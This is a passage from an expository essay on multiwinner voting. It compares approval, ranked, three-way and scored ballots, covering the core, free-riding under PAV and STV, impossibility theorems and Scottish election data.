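If the third voter is indifferent between a and c, she has no objection. If she has the ranking in the table, she and the second voter still prefer c, and the certificate shows only that their approval ballots don't record their complaint. The theorem thus proves that approval ballots are enough to satisfy a standard defined by approvals, but not that voters with more than two tiers of preference would find the result fair.

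Elections for one seat are a close parallel. The Droop quota is half the electorate, so a candidate is in the core if no rival is preferred by more than half of all voters. A Condorcet winner always passes this test, and by Inada's theorem one exists whenever voters have two-tier preferences. With richer preferences the core can be empty, as when three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab. In both kinds of election, two-tier preferences guarantee a result that may not exist under richer ones. Counting approvals is enough to find the Condorcet winner for one seat, but several seats require a much more elaborate rule.

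The assumption that voters count their approved winners is also necessary once candidates can have different costs. *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty* (2023) shows that the core can be empty in participatory budgeting if voters value approved projects by their cost. In participatory budgeting with numerical values, three voters are enough to make the core empty. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) gives an example with three projects that cost 2 each and a budget of 3, so only one project can be funded. The voters' values for the projects form a cycle. Whichever project wins, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative, and their combined share of the budget is 2, exactly what it costs.

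Weaker guarantees still hold with additive utilities. Munagala and colleagues proved that some committee always comes within a factor of 9.27 of their version of the core, which allows each voter one extra candidate when she compares the committee with an alternative. Skowron's *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) has since adapted harmonic entropy to numerical values and unequal costs, and obtained a guarantee about one candidate short of the core.

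Another option is to choose the committee by lottery. Cheng and colleagues proved that, for both approval ballots and rankings, some lottery over committees is stable, meaning that on average too few voters prefer any given alternative to the committee drawn. For the six voters, the lottery could give two seats to one group of candidates and one to the other, with all such committees equally likely. The average number of voters who prefer any given candidate to the whole committee would then be two-thirds, well below the two needed for an objection. After the draw, however, two particular voters will still have an objection.

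### Two tiers no longer secure honesty

The case so far assumes that voters approve exactly the candidates in their upper tier. With one seat, a two-tier voter has no reason to do anything else. Lederer (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory*, lists two-tier preferences among the ways to avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With several seats and a proportional rule, however, a two-tier voter can sometimes gain by approving a different set of candidates.

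Suppose 100 voters fill two seats using PAV. Of these, 41 approve a and c, 29 approve only b, and 30 approve only c.

| Committee | PAV score, honest ballots | PAV score if the 41 approve only a |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 70 | 70 |
| {a, c} | 91.5 | **71** |
| {b, c} | **100** | 59 |

With honest ballots, b and c win, and the 41 voters get one winner they approve of. If they leave c off their ballots, a and c win, and they get two. The 30 votes c receives from other voters are enough to elect it, so the 41 can use their votes for a. This is called free-riding. It would also work if only 18 of them did it.

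The 29 voters who approve b lose their only winner. They are fewer than the Droop quota of 33⅓, so they have no valid objection, and both committees are in the core for the honest ballots. Free-riding can therefore change who gets a seat even when the core's guarantee holds. More generally, a rule can guarantee fair shares only for the preferences that voters report.

A single voter can also gain by leaving candidates she likes off her ballot. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) gives an example with three seats, where three voters approve a, b and c, and two approve a, b and d. PAV elects {a, b, c}. If one of the last two voters instead approves only d, PAV elects {a, b, d}, and all three candidates she likes win.

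The plain count does not have this weakness. Adding a disliked candidate or dropping an approved one can never give a voter more approved winners. But the plain count can leave large groups without any seats. Peters asked whether some other rule could combine its honesty with fair shares, and proved that none can, even under very weak versions of both. His theorem applies when there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters that is a multiple of k. No rule that always picks exactly one committee then satisfies all three of these conditions:

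- Weak efficiency: if at least k candidates have some approval, a candidate whom nobody approves does not win.
- Proportionality: suppose any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common. If at least n/k voters approve c and nobody else, c wins.
- Strategyproofness: a voter cannot, by leaving approved candidates off her ballot, keep all her approved winners and gain another.

This form of strategyproofness assumes only that a voter prefers keeping all her approved winners and gaining one more. It does not otherwise depend on how she values the number of approved winners.

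The proof begins with three voters, four candidates and three seats. A computer found the steps, but a person can check them. The first few are:

| Ballots | Winners |
|---|---|
| ab, c, d | a, c, d |
| ab, ac, d | a, c, d |
| b, ac, d | b, c, d |

In the first row, proportionality requires c and d to win, and the third winner must be a or b. Suppose it is a. In the second row, d must still win. a and c must also win, because otherwise the second voter could elect both by dropping a, which would return the election to the first row. In the third row, b and d must win. The third winner is c, because if it were a, the first voter in the second row could have gained b by dropping a.

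More steps of the same kind show that the ballots ab, c and ad must elect a, b and c. The third voter then approves of only one winner, a. If she drops a from her ballot, the ballots match the first row, where a and d both win. She can therefore gain by misreporting, which contradicts strategyproofness. If the rule had elected b instead of a in the first row, the same argument would work with a and b swapped.

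The condition on the number of voters matters because, for some small electorates whose size is not a multiple of k, Peters's computer search found rules that meet all the other conditions. He dropped the requirement that the size be a multiple of k by strengthening proportionality. If a candidate c must win whenever more than n/(k+1) voters approve only c, whatever the other ballots look like, then no rule works for three or more seats and at least k² voters. With ten seats, this covers every election with 100 or more voters.

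Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, proved two similar theorems for elections in which voters approve parties, and a party can win several seats. They consider rules that treat all voters alike, and call a rule strategyproof if no voter can increase the number of seats held by parties she approves. Both theorems require at least three seats and a number of voters divisible by 2k:

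- If there are more parties than seats, no such rule also guarantees a seat to every party that at least n/k voters approve exclusively.
- If there are at least four parties, no such rule also guarantees ℓ seats to every party that at least ℓ × n/k voters approve exclusively.

With two seats, the conditions are compatible. Delemazure and colleagues describe a rule that usually gives both seats to the most approved party and splits them only when two or more parties are each approved by exactly half the voters. This technically meets the proportionality condition, but few people who want proportional representation would be happy with it.

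A weaker form of strategyproofness protects only voters without an approved winner, who have the most reason to misreport. Among Thiele's rules, only Chamberlin–Courant both prevents these voters from gaining by misreporting and gives a seat to every party that n/k voters approve exclusively. But it can leave a majority with a single seat, as it did in the ten-voter example.

### How serious is free-riding?

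The impossibility theorems show that a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, but she may not know when. If she leaves a candidate she approves of off her ballot and he turns out to need her vote, he may not be elected. Sinay and Gonen measured how many other ballots a voter must know before free-riding can be safe, meaning that it might help her and cannot hurt her, whatever the remaining ballots contain.

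Under PAV with n voters and k seats, a voter who knows n/k ballots, rounded up, may be able to free-ride safely by dropping a candidate she approves, because that many voters may already guarantee the candidate's election. Free-riding is never safe if she knows only n/(k+1) − 1 ballots, rounded down. With 10,000 voters and ten seats, it may be safe if she knows 1,000 ballots, but not if she knows 908 or fewer. With more seats, she needs to know fewer ballots. A union branch or an organised bloc might know enough ballots, but most individual voters would not. Voters willing to take a risk could act on much less information.

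Flatter weights make free-riding harder. Sinay and Gonen study rules in which a voter's jth approved winner counts d/(j + d − 1), where d = 1 gives PAV. With d = 2, the weights are 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and free-riding in the same election is never safe for a voter who knows 1,537 ballots or fewer. But a group must be twice as large as under PAV to be guaranteed representation. As d grows, the rule approaches a plain count of approvals, and the guarantee to smaller groups disappears.

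Defenders of approval ballots can also reply that ranked ballots do not prevent free-riding. Under the single transferable vote, a ranked method used in Irish parliamentary elections, a candidate who reaches the quota wins, and his surplus votes pass to the next candidates on those ballots. Suppose 100 voters fill two seats, so the quota is 34:

| Voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 41 | c, a, b |
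| 30 | c, b, a |
| 29 | b, a, c |

Candidate c wins with 71 first choices and has a surplus of 37. If each of the 71 ballots passes on an equal fraction of its value, a receives about 21 votes, and b rises from 29 to about 45 and takes the second seat. If the 41 voters instead rank a first and c second, a wins with 41 votes and passes a surplus of 7 to c, who also wins, with 37. As under PAV, the 41 voters secure both their favourites by letting others elect c.

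Proportional systems can avoid the problem by limiting what voters may express. Delemazure and colleagues point out that fair shares and strategyproofness are compatible if each voter supports exactly one party. But a voter who likes two parties equally then has to leave one out, even if she wants to be honest.

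## The case for ranked, three-way or scored ballots in committee elections

In the early 1980s the Royal Statistical Society filled six council seats at a time. Each member could vote for up to six candidates, and the six with the most votes won. One year a seventh candidate stood against the six official nominees. About a quarter of the members voted for him, but the other three-quarters voted for the official six, who took every seat. *The vote Package* (Raftery, Ševčíková and Silverman, 2021) reports that the society then switched to ranked ballots, and that the seventh candidate won a seat at the next election.

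The society could have kept its old ballots and changed only how it counted them. Suppose 75 members approve the six nominees and 25 approve only the seventh candidate. Under PAV, the seventh candidate would win a seat because he would add 25 points, while a sixth nominee would add 75/6 = 12.5.

Much of the criticism of approval voting for several seats concerns how votes are counted rather than the ballot itself. Raftery and colleagues mention two critics, Hill (1988) in *Some Aspects of Elections* and Brams and Fishburn in their 1983 book, and stress that the largest party or slate tends to win every seat. In a survey of voting systems, Brams and Fishburn list several that aim at proportional representation, including the Borda count and cumulative voting, and treat approval voting separately. That separation is fair if the most approved candidates win, but PAV produces proportional results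 from the same ballots. Hill's advice does concern the ballot, because he prefers Condorcet's method for one seat and the single transferable vote for several, and both need rankings.

Even with a proportional count, approval ballots do not show which approved candidate a voter likes best, whom she opposes or how much she cares.

### A favourite among the approved

Suppose 60 voters approve a₁, a₂ and a₃, 40 approve only b, and there are two seats. Under PAV, a committee of b and one of the other three scores 60 + 40 = 100, while a committee of two of those three scores 60 × 1½ = 90. Each group therefore gets one seat, but a₁, a₂ and a₃ tie for the larger group's seat. Even if all 60 prefer a₁, a fair lottery would give the seat to a₂ or a₃ two times out of three. The core does not break the tie, because each of the 60 has one approved winner whoever gets the seat.

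One voter can break the tie. If one of the 60 prefers a₃ and approves only a₃, the committee of a₃ and b still scores 100, while the committees of b with a₁ or a₂ fall to 99. So a₃ is elected instead of a₁, even though the other 59 voters, who approved all three, like a₁ best.

The 59 could approve only a₁, but this can lose a seat. If only 25 people had voted for b, approving all three would have won the larger group both seats, by 90 points to 85, while approving only a₁ would have won it just one seat.

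Lee (2017), in *How long is a piece of string?*, studies how many names a tactical voter should mark when the most approved candidates win. A voter who knows all the other ballots never needs to mark more names than there are seats. But Lee also found that if limits or the effort of voting encourage people to mark as few names as they need, stable outcomes exist only when voters largely agree. The first result is therefore weak support for limits such as Zurich's, where voters electing seven members of the regional government may approve at most seven.

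### The single transferable vote

On a ranked ballot, the 60 can put a₁ first and still list a₂ and a₃. The single transferable vote (STV) counts such ballots in rounds:

1. Each ballot counts for its first choice. The quota is the smallest whole number above n/(k+1), which is 34 for 100 voters and two seats.
2. A candidate who reaches the quota wins. The winner's ballots move to their next choices at a reduced weight, so that together they carry only the votes above the quota.
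3. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and those ballots move to their next choices at their current weight.
4. The count continues until all the seats are full, or until only as many candidates remain as there are seats to fill.

Suppose the 60 disagree about their three candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | a₁, a₂, a₃ |
| 20 | a₂, a₁, a₃ |
| 15 | a₃, a₂, a₁ |
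| 40 | b |

Candidate b wins a seat with 40 votes. The surplus of 6 is lost because b's supporters ranked nobody else. Then a₃ is eliminated and 15 ballots move to a₂, who wins the other seat with 35. Giving the seats to the two candidates with the most first choices would have elected a₁ instead of a₂, although 35 of the other 60 voters prefer a₂ to a₁.

STV's main guarantee is proportionality for solid coalitions, which the philosopher Michael Dummett formulated in 1984. A solid coalition is a group of voters who all rank the same set of candidates above everyone else, though not necessarily in the same order. If the group is large enough to deserve ℓ seats, at least ℓ of those candidates must win, or all of them if there are fewer than ℓ. The 60 voters form a solid coalition, so one of their three candidates wins however they order the three. Raftery and colleagues point out that a group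 also loses nothing by putting up more candidates.

A lower choice on an STV ballot counts only after every candidate ranked above it has been elected or eliminated. Listing a₂ second therefore cannot hurt a₁, whereas also approving a₂ under PAV can make a₁ lose the seat. But voters can still gain by free-riding under STV.

A voter who likes a₁ and a₂ equally should not have to invent an order. Raftery and colleagues' software includes a version of STV that accepts ties. Haris Aziz and Barton Lee proposed another option, the expanding approvals rule, which counts only first choices, then first and second choices, and so on. Whenever a candidate's supporters have a quota of voting weight left, that candidate wins and the supporters lose that much weight. Aziz and Lee also extended Dummett's guarantee to ballots with ties. Talmon and Page (2021), in *Proportionality in Committee Selection with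 Negative Feelings*, note that this extension includes proportional justified representation, a standard for approval ballots, as a special case. A ranked ballot that allows ties can serve voters with two tiers as well as voters with more.

### How many candidates voters rank

These advantages depend partly on voters ranking enough candidates. McCune and Naber (2026), in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, studied 1,070 Scottish local elections with almost 5.5 million ballots. Voters could rank as many candidates as they liked, but 58 percent ranked fewer candidates than there were seats. Only 13 percent ranked all the candidates or all but one.

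A ballot is exhausted if it ranks none of the candidates remaining in the final round. As an example, McCune and Naber recount the ballots from Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House as if it had filled two seats. Mary Peltola had 75,787 first choices, 12,929 above the quota, so her ballots would transfer to their next choices at about 0.17 of their weight. The 23,733 ballots that ranked only her would be exhausted. They made up 12.6 percent of all ballots, but their exhaustion would remove only 2.2 percent of the total voting weight, because most of their weight had helped to elect her.

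The Scottish figures show a similar difference:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Exhausted ballots | 27.9% |
| Exhausted ballots whose first choice lost | 5.4% |
| Exhausted ballots with no winner among the top k choices | 2.4% |
| Voting weight lost | 7.1% |

In 477 local elections in New South Wales, where voters must rank at least half as many candidates as there are seats, 20.9 percent of ballots were exhausted and 6.6 percent of the weight was lost.

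McCune and Naber tested whether longer rankings might have changed the Scottish results. They first added the strongest loser as the next choice on every ballot that omitted that candidate. This changed 20 percent of the seats, but so many voters are very unlikely to share a next choice. When they instead completed each short ballot using the choices of voters whose longer rankings began the same way, only 3.5 percent of the seats changed.

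A short ranking is ambiguous in much the same way as a blank on an approval ballot. The voter may be indifferent among the remaining candidates, find ranking them tedious, or fear helping someone she dislikes. In 35 of the 50 elections with the most ballot exhaustion, two candidates from the Scottish National Party (SNP) were competing for the last seat, so many voters may have been indifferent between them.

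Even a long ranking may have little effect. In Rutherglen Central and North in 2022, the Labour candidate Martin Lennon reached the quota of 1,270 exactly. He had no surplus to pass on, so his ballots lost all their weight, including 988 that ranked his colleague Jack McGinty second. McGinty was eliminated by about 13 votes. If the quota had been one vote higher, Lennon would have been elected one round later with a large surplus, and McGinty would have won a seat too.

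The guarantee for solid coalitions also matters less in practice than in theory. Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Practice*, tested it on the Scottish elections, using the Hare quota. In 27.5 percent of them, no solid coalition was large enough to restrict the result, so every possible committee met the guarantee. This share was still 21.8 percent after they completed the rankings, so short ballots were not the main reason. Even a method that lets a bare majority choose the whole committee violated the guarantee in only nine elections.

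In a Midlothian ward in 2012, the two Labour candidates together had 2,099 first choices, but only 1,624 voters ranked both of them above everyone else, fewer than the Hare quota of 1,711. Some Labour voters ranked only one name, and many voters mixed parties. All 35 possible committees met the guarantee. Scotland's version of STV elected one candidate each from Labour, the SNP and the Greens, while Meek STV elected two from Labour and one from the SNP.

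In about three-quarters of the Scottish elections, STV elected the candidates with the most first choices. Lower choices changed the result in the remaining quarter. This evidence weakens the argument about fallback choices more than the argument about favourites, because the 60 voters can elect a₁ by ranking a₁ first, even if they rank nobody else.

The Scottish data also suggest that an empty core may be rare with ranked ballots. Bardal and colleagues use local stability, which requires that no group of at least n/k voters all prefer the same losing candidate to every winner. Some sets of rankings allow no locally stable committee, but all 1,070 elections had at least one.

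### Opposed or indifferent?

In the 60/40 election, the 40 voters who approve b leave a₁, a₂ and a₃ unmarked. They may be content with a₁ but strongly opposed to a₂. If they could say so, the count could break the tie in a way that pleased both groups.

*The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) resolves the ambiguity of blanks by treating every unmarked candidate as disapproved. Under its principle, a group of voters who all leave a candidate unmarked can block that candidate if they each approve enough others, even if some of them have no opinion of the candidate.

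Three-way ballots let voters approve, disapprove or stay neutral. Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*, give an example with ten seats and three sets of candidates:

| | Set C₁ (10 candidates) | Set C₂ (7 candidates) | Set C₃ (10 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 voters | neutral | approve | approve |
| 40 voters | approve | disapprove | neutral |

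If PAV counts only the approvals, it elects four candidates from C₁ and six from the other two sets. All six may come from C₂, even though the 40 voters would prefer candidates from C₃ and the 60 would be just as satisfied with them. Subtracting disapprovals from approvals, as the Polish city of Sopot did in participatory budgeting, would instead elect all ten candidates in C₃ and leave the 40 with nobody they approve.

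Deciding what each group deserves is harder once voters can oppose candidates. Talmon and Page considered letting any group large enough for a seat claim one if some member approves a candidate whom no other member disapproves. Sometimes no committee can satisfy this standard. Suppose five voters fill two seats from three candidates. Two voters are neutral about everyone, and each of the others approves a different candidate and disapproves the other two. One candidate must lose, and that candidate's supporter can join the two neutral voters to claim a seat. One of their weaker standards, which ignores disapprovals, can always be met.

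Kraiczy and colleagues propose two definitions of a fair share. The first counts keeping out a disapproved candidate as a success equal to electing an approved one. To find a group's fair share, add the number of candidates its members all approve, up to k, to the number they all disapprove, then multiply the sum by the group's share of the electorate. For the 40 voters, this is 0.4 × (10 + 7) = 6.8 successes. If PAV counts successes this way, it elects all ten candidates in C₃. The 40 voters get seven successes from the exclusion of C₂, but none of the candidates they approve is elected. If they had stayed neutral about C₂, PAV would have given them four seats.

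By this definition, PAV comes close to giving every group its fair share on average. But voters can waste influence by disapproving a candidate who would have lost anyway. Suppose three voters approve b and disapprove a, two approve only c, and there is one seat. Electing b scores 3 × 1½ = 4.5, while electing c scores 3 + 2 = 5, so c wins. If the three had not disapproved a, b would have won by 3 to 2. Kraiczy and colleagues suggest ignoring such disapprovals, but under PAV no way of choosing which ones to ignore always meets all their conditions.

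Their second definition, which they consider more suitable for representative bodies, treats representation and opposition separately. A group can claim seats for a candidate it supports only if it is still large enough after subtracting the number of voters who disapprove of that candidate. Opponents also gain a limited veto. In the example, C₂ has 60 supporters and 40 opponents, a margin of 20 percent of the electorate, so at most two of the ten winners may come from C₂.

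The method of equal shares can satisfy both requirements. It gives each voter a budget of k/n, and a seat normally costs 1. A candidate's supporters split the price as evenly as their remaining money allows, and the method repeatedly elects the candidate for whom the largest individual payment is smallest. Kraiczy and colleagues raise the price to the number of supporters divided by the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. A candidate in C₂ costs 60/(60 − 40) = 3, and every other candidate costs 1. With these prices, the method elects six candidates from C₃ and four from C₁. Kraiczy and colleagues also proved that no rule that adds up voters' scores for a committee, as PAV does, can guarantee this kind of representation while counting disapprovals against a committee.

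Three-way ballots can hurt minorities when voters are polarised. Suppose that in the 60/40 election each side also disapproves all the other side's candidates. The adjusted method of equal shares excludes b because b has more opponents than supporters. Each of the other three candidates costs 3, but the 60 voters have only 60 × 2/100 = 1.2 to spend, so nobody wins. If PAV counts successes, electing b and one other candidate scores 133⅓, while electing two of a₁, a₂ and a₃, or only one of them and leaving a seat empty, scores 150. Either way, b's supporters lose the seat that approval ballots would have given them.

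### Strength of preference

A scored ballot can also show how much a voter prefers one candidate to another. Suppose the 60 voters are divided between a₁ and a₂:

| Voters | Score for a₁ | Score for a₂ | Score for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 29 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the voters rank the candidates and nobody ranks a₃ first, STV elects b and a₁, because a₁ has 31 first choices to 29 for a₂. But the 31 voters who rank a₁ first hardly mind which of the two wins, while the 29 who rank a₂ first care a great deal, so a₂ has the higher total score, 569 to 339.

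With scores, the method of equal shares charges supporters in proportion to the scores they gave and elects the candidate with the lowest price per point. Here it elects a₂ first and then stops, because b's supporters have only 40 × 2/100 = 0.8 to spend. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, fill seats left empty by this method with Phragmén's rule, which gives all voters money at the same rate until a group of supporters can afford a candidate. Phragmén's rule would elect b, whose supporters need only another 0.2.

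Adding up scores would give more influence to voters who use higher numbers, but in this method every voter has the same budget. Someone who raises all her scores also pays a larger share of each winner's price.

*Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, published in October 2026, examines which fairness guarantees still hold when voters score candidates. It starts from EJR+, a condition for approval ballots. EJR+ requires that if all members of a group that deserves ℓ seats approve the same losing candidate, at least one of them approves ℓ or more winners. Unlike extended justified representation, EJR+ does not require the group to agree on ℓ candidates.

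The paper extends EJR+ to scored ballots in a version that holds "up to one" candidate, and proves that the method of equal shares always satisfies it. Suppose every member of a group that deserves ℓ seats gives the same losing candidate a score of v. Then at least one member's scores for the winners must add up to more than (ℓ − 1)v. On approval ballots, v is 1 and the total is a whole number, so it must be at least ℓ, but with scores it may be only slightly above (ℓ − 1)v.

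For a group that deserves one seat, any positive total is enough to meet the guarantee. Suppose 100 voters fill two seats. Half of them value x at 10 and y at 1, and the other half value y at 10 and x at 0. The method of equal shares elects y first, because y has 550 points and x has 500. The first half pays about 0.09 of y's price, which leaves them with 0.91 of the price of a seat, too little to buy x. Electing y meets the guarantee for them because y is worth 1 to each of them, although they could have afforded x, worth 10 to each, if they had not paid for y.

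An exact version, without allowing for an extra candidate, is impossible because if two voters fill one seat and support different candidates, one of them will have no elected candidate they support.

The paper also describes a weakness in the standards for approval ballots. Suppose 1,000 voters fill 20 seats from three sets of ten candidates, A, B and C. Of these voters, 500 approve A and B, 499 approve only A, and one approves all three. Only one voter approves anyone in C, yet the committee made up of A and C is in the core, because the 500 voters deserve ten seats and already have ten approved winners in A. A stronger form of EJR+ rejects this committee because the other voters also approve A, so the 500 should not have to use their whole share of seats on it. PAV elects A and B from the same ballots, so fixing this problem does not require a new type of ballot.

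### Rankings with a threshold

Voters could also rank the candidates and draw a line below the last one they approve. Brams and Sanver argue for collecting both rankings and approvals in single-seat elections.

In a committee election, approvals could determine how many seats each group deserves, and rankings could decide who fills them. In the 60/40 election, PAV would narrow the choice to b with a₁, a₂ or a₃, and the rankings would then choose a₁. But if rankings were used only to break ties, one voter who approves only a₃ could remove the tie and the rankings would have no effect. The rankings could instead choose among all the committees in the core, which would still include the committee of a₁ and b. Whichever committee won would keep the core's guarantee for approvals, but that guarantee does not cover how groups rank the candidates they approve.

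Marking a threshold would also show what a voter means when she stops ranking, which researchers who have only rankings must guess. Caiata and colleagues treat each voter's top k choices as approved, though they acknowledge other methods. With two seats, this would count the 40 voters as approving b and one other candidate, whom they might find unacceptable. Marking the threshold on the ranking itself would also prevent voters from ranking an unapproved candidate above an approved one, as some French participants did on separate ballots.

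Ranking the candidates and drawing a line takes more effort than either task alone, and the Scottish ballots suggest that many people would rank only two or three names. None of these ballot formats would help a voter who wants either of two candidates but not both.

| Ballot | What it records | What it asks of voters | Known guarantees for committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Which candidates the voter approves | A yes-or-no decision on each candidate | Some committee is always in the core, and a computer can find one efficiently |
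| Ranking | The order of the candidates, as far as the voter ranks them | Comparisons between candidates, including ones she likes equally if ties are not allowed | STV gives solid coalitions their share of seats, but the core can be empty |
| Three-way | Support, opposition and neutrality | A choice of three answers for each candidate | PAV gives groups close to their share of successes on average, or equal shares with adjusted prices gives representation and a limited veto |
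| Scores | Order and strength of preference | A number for each candidate | The method of equal shares satisfies EJR+ up to one candidate, but the core can be empty |
| Ranking with a threshold | Order and approval | A ranking and a line | The guarantees for approvals or those for rankings, depending on the count |
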